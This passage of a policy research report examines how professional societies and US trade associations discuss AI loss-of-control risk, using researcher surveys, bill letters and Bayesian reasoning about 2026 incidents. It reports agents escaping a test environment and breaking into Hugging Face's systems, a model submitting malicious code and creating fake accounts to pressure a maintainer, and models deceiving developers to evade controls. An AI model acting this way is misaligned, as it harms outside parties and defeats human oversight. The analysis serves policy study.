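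The Canadian Bar Association offers a useful comparison because it answered two consultations of different breadth. In October 2026 its sections for privacy law and intellectual property law responded to a federal consultation on AI transparency. CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026) summarises their four recommendations:

- Disclosure rules should apply only where people would reasonably take AI-generated or altered content as authentic.
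- People should know when they are dealing with an AI and not a person, particularly where their rights are at stake.
- Canada should have a risk-based system for reporting AI incidents, coordinated with existing rules on privacy breaches and particular industries.
- The law should divide responsibility for AI agents clearly between the businesses that deploy them and the platforms, and set periods for keeping records.

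The last two recommendations are relevant to loss of control but don't mention it. The lawyers' stated worry is that agents may need more personal information than someone would share in a single conversation. An agent that copied itself to an outside server without touching personal data would not raise that worry. Whether anyone had to report it would depend on how the new reporting system defined an incident. The lawyers sensibly wanted to avoid low-value reports that obscure serious ones, but an early failure of control may look minor when it happens.

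This consultation is a weak test because the government department that ran it set the agenda. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* organised the discussion around five areas where transparency problems arise, and asked where gaps in transparency remained.

The same two sections had earlier answered a much broader survey on Canada's whole AI strategy, and their response covered building safe AI systems, among other subjects. CBA National's *Priorities and concerns* reports that they wanted a law requiring that people be told when AI is involved, have decisions explained to them, and have access to human review and redress. Yet even in this broader survey, their five detailed reforms all concerned intellectual property or related rights in data. One was a public fund to pay 50 to 75 percent of the cost of obtaining patents abroad. Patent lawyers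 would gain work from that fund, so it is hard to separate their expertise from their self-interest. The summary notes that its list of suggestions is incomplete, so the lawyers may also have raised other risks.

In February 2023 the American Bar Association's House of Delegates, several hundred lawyers who vote on the association's policy, adopted a resolution urging AI developers to keep their systems subject to human authority, oversight and control. The resolution also called for accountability and traceability. The delegates did not describe systems that might resist control, but they presented control as a duty of responsible developers, and a regulator could build on that.

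### BCS and IEEE on advanced AI

BCS published its open letter in July 2023, less than two months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. More than 1,300 people signed the BCS letter. They said that AI is not an existential threat to humanity and will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about its development and use. They also called for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation.

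Officials still heard about the risk because it was denied rather than omitted, and the UK government went on to discuss the loss of human control in 2024. The denial is also narrower than it looks, since someone can think human extinction absurd and still worry about a bounded loss of control, such as an agent that spreads through a hospital network faster than staff can shut it down.

BCS had an interest in the letter even if no AI company was behind it. BCS awards professional qualifications in computing, which would be worth more if people needed recognised credentials to work on AI. Many signatories were no doubt sincere, as were many who signed the statement on extinction. Neither list shows what a typical computer scientist thought, because people chose whether to sign.

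IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is better evidence that a professional society can raise the subject unprompted. Volunteers wrote it as guidance for engineers and policymakers. Its first two drafts, from December 2016 and a year later, each had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and superintelligence. The document warned that unexpected behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable and autonomous, and that adding safety to such systems afterwards may be difficult.

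The chapter's two chairs worked for the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both non-profits that focus on catastrophic risks from AI. Volunteers on a committee can therefore include an unfamiliar risk as easily as they can omit one, if people who work on that risk join.

The finished edition, which IEEE published in 2019, omitted that chapter. It also omitted the chapters on autonomous weapons and on mixed reality (technology that blends virtual and physical surroundings), which suggests a general reorganisation rather than a decision against this one subject. Chapters on law, policy, personal data and well-being remained. A regulator who read only the 2019 edition would have found no chapter on the problem.

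### What AI researchers say worries them most

A professional society could more easily defend its silence about losing control of AI if people in its field seldom worried about it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes what its authors believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The University College London team invited 99,516 randomly selected researchers who had recently posted AI preprints, and the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about three-quarters from people at universities and research organisations.

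One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and 3,718 wrote something. The team sorted these answers by hand, giving each up to three topics. Some of the results were:

| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Accuracy and other limits on performance | 4.0% |
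| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Models nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only 3 percent were most worried about existential risk, and they present this as a correction to public debate. But loss of control, as defined here, covers more than existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers into topics, points out that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. Together, existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment come to 8.4 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fell under more than one topic.

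By the same measure, researchers did not name the standard compliance harms much more often than control. Bias, privacy and accuracy together come to at most 12.5 percent, and researchers named control as often as privacy. If the societies reflected these worries, they would write mainly about misuse, misinformation and jobs, and would give control about as much space as privacy. Their submissions instead focus on redress and traceability, which computing professionals and lawyers know how to provide. This supports the explanation that societies emphasize what their members know how to do, rather than mirror their field's worries.

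One statement that does resemble the survey is an April 2023 letter on AI's future from nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers. They listed concerns about errors, biased recommendations, privacy, bad actors and jobs, but not loss of control.

Working for a company does not seem to explain which researchers worry about extinction. According to Karanam, the share who do was about the same in universities and industry. It varied more with whether researchers considered artificial general intelligence inevitable. Of those who did, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

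The survey is large but has weaknesses. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent matches the 7,595 people who started it, but only 5,318, or 5.3 percent of those invited, finished. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part. The answers also date from summer 2024, before AI agents were doing long tasks on their own, and researchers may well answer differently now.

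Offering a list of possible answers may have affected the results here, as in the Commission's 2020 questionnaire. Few researchers named privacy when asked to give a single worry in their own words, but they put the use of data without consent among their top three when the team offered a list of harms. The results differ partly because respondents could pick several harms from the list.

### Why a top worry is not a probability

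The 3 percent figure is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry. It does not measure how likely they think catastrophe is, or show that the other 97 percent dismiss the danger. Suppose every researcher thought AI had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction but was certain to flood elections with false information. They might all name misinformation as their greatest worry, and the share naming existential risk would be zero.

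Now suppose that 3.4 percent of researchers named extinction and put its chance at 90 percent, while everyone else put it at zero. The share naming extinction would match the survey, but the average estimate would be only about 3 percent (0.034 × 90%). The group in which a smaller share named extinction would have the higher average estimate.

A respondent's greatest worry depends on how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether the respondent expects to encounter it personally. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1 percent can still rank it first because so much is at stake.

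In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*. They asked some respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked others about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

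These numbers can't all be taken at face value. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause disaster, so disaster from that cause cannot be more likely than disaster from AI overall. Yet the group that answered the narrower question gave the higher median. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers show that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but they are a very imprecise measure of its likelihood.

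O'Donovan and colleagues note that the organisation behind the survey concentrates on existential risk. They also argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having special access to the future and hides their uncertainty. The organisation's focus is a reason to check the survey's wording, and the objection to forecasts has some force. But the answers did show disagreement, since many respondents gave very low probabilities while a large minority gave 10 percent or more.

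The two surveys are compatible. Few researchers ranked extinction first, but many thought it had a chance of several percent or more. These results justify a professional society writing more about misuse than about loss of control, but not leaving loss of control out.

Neither survey describes the membership of ACM, IEEE or BCS. Many members of these societies maintain databases or design circuits and may never have thought much about advanced AI. A society could survey its members to learn their views. AAAI has come closest to doing this. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In a separate question, 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing artificial general intelligence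 directly. A government could not learn from either result whether members think people could keep control of the systems they are building.

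## Whether trade associations changed position as evidence of loss of control grew

In 2024 several US trade associations opposed safety rules for the most capable AI models, arguing that the dangers were hypothetical. If the lack of evidence was their real reason, their position should change once evidence arrives. If they mainly wanted to spare their members new duties, it should change less, or at times largely unrelated to the evidence. We can compare the associations' letters from before and after 2026 disclosures by developers and government testers of several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits. Congress debated rules for frontier models in the same months.

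### What became known in 2026

During a UK AI Security Institute test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm resulted. That same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

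These incidents are evidence about how likely a worse one is. None of them was a loss of control in the sense used here, because people regained control without great difficulty.

How far they should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they were. Suppose that in 2024 an association gave a 10 percent chance to the view that frontier agents are seriously hard to control. It thought a breakout by the end of 2026 had a 60 percent chance of happening if that view was right and a 5 percent chance if it was wrong. After a breakout, Bayes' rule gives the view a new probability of

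(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

The association should now consider the view more likely than not. But if it had regarded breakouts as ordinary security failures, with a 50 percent chance of happening even when agents are easy to control, its estimate would rise only to about 12 percent. An association can therefore honestly remain unworried by the incidents, though this is harder for one that had called the danger imaginary.

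### Letters on the California and New York bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms" and to be able to shut a model down. Those harms included mass-casualty weapons and severe damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Some opponents denied the risk outright. Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that the bill made developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". In a joint letter asking for a veto, NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It also cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat.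 Even if that research was right, it would have been little reassurance about the incidents of 2026, because a model can break out of a test environment without learning new skills on its own.

A letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and five other associations (CalChamber, 2024) came closer to addressing loss of control. The bill would have required developers to report when a model was "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. The associations objected that the bill did not define "unsafe", so developers would have to guess what to report. This is a fair criticism of the drafting and does not deny the risk. But the associations did not propose a definition, and the clause describes rather well what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed two years later.

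By August the argument had become harsher. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on behalf of a coalition, referred to "speculative CBRN risks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It objected that requiring a kill switch and requiring data centres to identify their customers violated customers' privacy and security. The objection makes sense for the identity checks, but it is much less clear how a shutdown mechanism violates anyone's privacy. The coalition did not discuss what the mechanism was for.

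The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for a veto. It called the requirements "premature" and worried about small businesses that use open-source models, but never described the catastrophic risks the bill addressed. Calling a rule premature implies that a later one might be acceptable. In 2025, California Assembly staff quoted the International AI Safety Report on the difficulty with this position, which is that early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

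As early as October 2024, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law (ITI and ARI, 2024). Although they justified this on grounds of innovation, American leadership and national security, their letter is evidence that trade associations do not always oppose federal work on AI safety. However, a testing institute places few duties on companies.

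In 2025, Senate Bill 53 replaced the vetoed bill with lighter duties, mainly on transparency and incident reporting. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, told legislators that the bill's concept of catastrophic risk was unworkable and that the bill regulated a single technology instead of high-risk uses. According to a California Assembly staff analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, Chamber of Progress opposed it, and CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. The staff warned that some of these positions might predate the latest amendments. The bill became law in September 2025.

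New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the version legislators debated in June 2025, covered both the use of models to make weapons and serious crimes committed by models without meaningful human intervention. CCIA (2025) opposed it in a letter that discussed only developers' liability for what other people do with their models and the bill's effect on open-source software. It compared developers to an engine maker, who is not to blame when a mechanic modifies the engine and it explodes. The analogy depends on a third party being at fault, and there may be none when a model acts outside its limits without anyone asking it to. The letter supplements an earlier joint letter, so it does not set out all of CCIA's objections.

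Before 2026, the associations' positions on loss of control ranged from openly denying the risk to not mentioning it. The dangers they did discuss nearly always involved a person misusing a model.

### BSA and TechNet on federal frontier legislation

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law on frontier AI called the Great American AI Act. They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. According to a summary by Trahan's office (2026), the bill also contains an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10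 million per violation per day.

Associations that had fought the state bills were warmer towards this one. In June BSA (2026) called the draft "a credible and substantive effort" to advance frontier model safety, though it wanted to discuss definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting. In July TechNet welcomed the FRONTIER Act and said America needed a federal framework for evaluating "national security risks". But NetChoice objected to the June draft's auditing regime, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

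BSA's change was larger. Less than a year after objecting that California was regulating a technology rather than its uses, it accepted a category of models that regulators would identify partly by the computing power used to train them. In its 10 July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) wrote that protections "may be appropriate" for frontier models that pose material national security risks, and specified the risks and incidents it wanted covered.

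These can be compared with California's law, which BSA had called unworkable. The law defines catastrophic risks by their cause and a minimum level of damage, and separately lists incidents that developers must report.

| What California's law covers | Whether BSA's letter names it |
|---|---|
| Risk: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes, in similar words |
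| Risk: a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Partly. BSA refers to help with advanced cyberattacks |
| Risk: other serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight | No |
| Risk: a model evading the control of its developer or user | No |
| Incident: outsiders altering or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), with injury or death | Yes, without the condition about injury |
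| Incident: loss of control, with injury or death | No |
| Incident: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | No |

BSA kept the items in which a person does something wrong and left out those in which a model escapes human direction. The breach of Hugging Face would probably not have counted as a reportable incident under BSA's wording, because the agents were not assisting an attacker and nobody had tampered with their weights. BSA gave tampering only as an example, so it might have accepted other incidents, but its description of the risks that legislation should target leaves less room for other cases.

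BSA's letter, which left out loss of control, is among the better evidence for the narrowing account. BSA's members include Microsoft and OpenAI, both of which had signed the EU code of practice a year earlier, committing them to assess that risk. BSA could have asked either company about it. The letter does not show why BSA left the risk out, and neither company's own advice to the committee is available for comparison. The letter also predates the October reports by Anthropic and the UK institute, so it shows what BSA thought before much of the evidence was public.

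TechNet's phrase "national security risks" is vaguer. It could include loss of control, but it leads officials to think of foreign governments, weapons and theft, so the statement is best classified as relabelling.

### CCIA in the middle of the year

CCIA changed less. In January CCIA (2026) told New York legislators that the recently enacted RAISE Act set the state "down a concerning path". In March CCIA (2026) supported a Senate bill that would have government agencies and AI companies develop standards together. Four days later the White House published its plan for a national AI law, and CCIA (2026) warned that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" might invite legal challenge.

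CCIA's most revealing document is its July submission to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four UK regulators coordinate their work. The forum had asked about consumers' attitudes to AI, including AI agents. CCIA's *Response to Call for Input* reported a poll the association had commissioned, in which people worried most about unreliable systems and dangerous errors, threats to privacy, humans losing control, and biased decisions. CCIA told the regulators about loss of control although they had not asked about it, which is evidence against the idea that associations keep quiet about the subject.

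CCIA's use of the finding fits the narrowing account better. It commented that many of these risks "fundamentally speak to the quality of AI models" and that better models would diminish many of them. It then used this point to argue against copyright rules that limit the available training data.

The argument that more training data makes models better, and therefore safer, is sound for errors, since a model that misreads fewer contracts is safer to use. It is doubtful for loss of control, because an agent that is better at getting around obstacles is also better at getting around restrictions. Better models reduce this risk only if they are also more likely to stay within limits, which more training data does not guarantee.

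CCIA also argued that agents will compete on how well users can control them, so regulators should be cautious about assuming that the market has failed. Someone who buys a shopping agent wants it to ask before spending money, but the market gives much less protection to people who never bought the agent. Hugging Face, for example, was not the user of the agents that broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it was "too easy" to blame the agent and hold nobody accountable, White reports.

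On misuse and misalignment, CCIA recommended international consensus informed by specialists such as the UK AI Security Institute, and it praised voluntary testing with that institute. The submission thus combines relabelling with assigning the problem to someone else, though to a body that has the expertise. It is more informative than the letter on the RAISE Act, but CCIA did not conclude that developers should have any new duty.

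### The US Chamber of Commerce in October

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published two submissions on 26 October, after Anthropic had disclosed its incidents. In the first, on ten AI proposals before the New York City Council, Tomkowitz (2026) no longer called regulation premature. He wrote that the question was "not whether AI should be governed" but whether the rules would be targeted and workable.

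Some of his requests would help address loss of control. He supported emergency planning, protection for employees who report public safety concerns in good faith, and transparency about AI incidents, as long as companies had time to check the facts. He opposed requiring outside validation before a company may sell or use an AI system, partly because the requirement would also cover low-risk products. The Chamber had offered nothing this specific in 2024.

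But Tomkowitz never described an AI system acting outside anyone's control. He testified for the Chamber that "frontier or high-impact AI systems" are riskier than ordinary business software, but did not explain what the risk was.

The second submission provides little evidence on whether the Chamber changed position. Crenshaw (2026) commented for the Chamber on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions and chatbots, which are about compliance harms, so loss of control would have been out of place. He asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, for permission to name categories of data sources instead of each source, and for a narrower test of when software has influenced a decision. The comments show that the Chamber resists detailed duties on compliance harms too, as companies did on JTC 21.

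### Accepting a frontier category to protect other software

An association may accept rules for frontier models to help it resist broader regulation, even if its view of the risk hasn't changed. If the law treats a handful of models as dangerous, the association can argue that everything else is safe enough to leave alone.

Tomkowitz's testimony fits this explanation closely. He made routine software look harmless by contrasting it with frontier systems, and he cited the RAISE Act, a state law on catastrophic risk, as a reason for the city to ask whether it needed its own bills on chatbots and advertising.

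BSA's letter fits it as well. The association lists 44 members, most of which sell business software and do not train frontier models. It asked Congress to apply the duties only to models that both exceed a high threshold of computing power and meet a test of capabilities. Each condition exempts some models that the other would have covered. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is ten times the EU's figure, and most of BSA's members could accept the category without taking on any duties.

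In a 2024 letter, CalChamber and its co-signatories criticised this kind of threshold, arguing that equating size with risk would miss small models that "can present much greater risks" than large ones. TechNet signed the letter, and two years later it welcomed a bill that relies on the same figure of 10²⁶. BSA has not contradicted itself, because it did not sign.

Unlike the narrowing account, this explanation implies that an association can help legislators pass a law on frontier models, because an association that wants a boundary has a reason to agree that something beyond it is dangerous. The agreement may even make loss of control easier to regulate later, since the duties, audits and responsible official will already exist. But the association also gets to describe the risk, and a law on BSA's terms would cover the right developers but not the problem that their agents had just demonstrated.

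The explanation also accounts for the timing. BSA accepted a frontier category in June and July, before the autumn disclosures but after California and New York had passed their laws. By then its members faced state duties regardless of BSA's position, and a federal law could replace those duties with a single set. This order of events matches the narrowing account's prediction that associations begin to speak about a risk once the law already imposes a duty.

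### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum focuses on frontier AI and has no other software interests to defend. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. From the start, its research priorities included scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Its June 2025 report on risk taxonomies and thresholds treats advanced autonomous behaviour as a risk area alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

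So an industry body addressed the problem before the incidents, without a US law requiring it to. This supports the expectation that an association of frontier developers will raise loss of control more readily than a broad one. Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both the forum and BSA, so a lack of knowledge at those companies cannot explain the difference between the two bodies. The other members or the purpose of each body more likely explains it.

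The comparison is limited because the forum mostly writes technical guidance for developers, while BSA's letter advised a Senate committee, and a body may discuss a risk more freely with engineers than with legislators. The forum, too, used the language of national security in its 2025 response on the US AI Action Plan. Its guidance also leaves each company considerable freedom to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The guidance is therefore good evidence that industry bodies can name and define the risk, but weaker evidence that they want the government to require companies to act on it.

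### The advocacy groups' letter of September 2026

By September senators were negotiating their own bill. They discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they referred directly to "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" and said that companies had not been fully open about them. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further.

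This letter makes clear what its signatories feared, unlike BSA's and TechNet's statements on the same subject. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which specialises in advanced AI. This weakens the argument that a body without technical expertise has to leave loss of control to others. Such a body can sign a letter with specialists to warn about the risk without claiming expertise itself.

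The letter is an imperfect baseline for the trade associations because it came two months after BSA's, and the summer's incidents had made the subject much easier to raise. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund exist partly to warn about catastrophic risk and would have done so without any incidents. A better comparison would be with what Consumer Reports and the other generalist groups said in 2024. If they were silent then and spoke in 2026, they responded to evidence in a way that the trade associations mostly did not.

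ARI's demands seem to have grown. In 2024 it joined ITI in asking Congress to authorise a safety institute, and in 2026 it wanted enforceable rules and compulsory audits.

### Little time, different bills and divided members

Only a few months separate the main disclosures from the latest statements. Associations consult their members before adopting a position, so a letter from October may reflect a policy a committee agreed on in spring. BSA's and TechNet's statements on federal legislation predate the autumn reports. The Chamber's testimony is the only statement on frontier AI from a broad association that clearly came after those reports, and it concerned a city council's proposals.

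The bills also differ. SB 1047 threatened developers with heavy penalties and liability, while SB 53 mostly required disclosure. Unlike either state bill, the federal FRONTIER Act offered the associations pre-emption, meaning it would override state laws on the same subject. TechNet had wanted this for years, and in July it applauded two senators for agreeing on a pause in state laws about AI model development. TechNet may therefore support the federal bill more because of pre-emption than because it sees the risk differently.

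Companies also disagree with one another. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow frontier development, and White reports that OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal. An association whose other members sell cloud services or office software could hardly adopt that position, since slower progress would delay products they depend on. Its silence may reflect its members' failure to agree, as the narrowing account describes, rather than a judgement that the incidents were unimportant. But members who disagreed about the pace of development could still have told Congress that agents had escaped their limits.

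A change to the FRONTIER Act may soon help distinguish between these explanations. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. If TechNet and BSA continue to support the bill without full pre-emption, concern about frontier risk becomes a more plausible reason for their support. If they turn against it while the evidence keeps growing, they probably wanted pre-emption. The full text of the revised bill had not appeared by the end of November. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks there had stalled by late September. The associations have therefore not yet had to take a position on a final text in either chamber.
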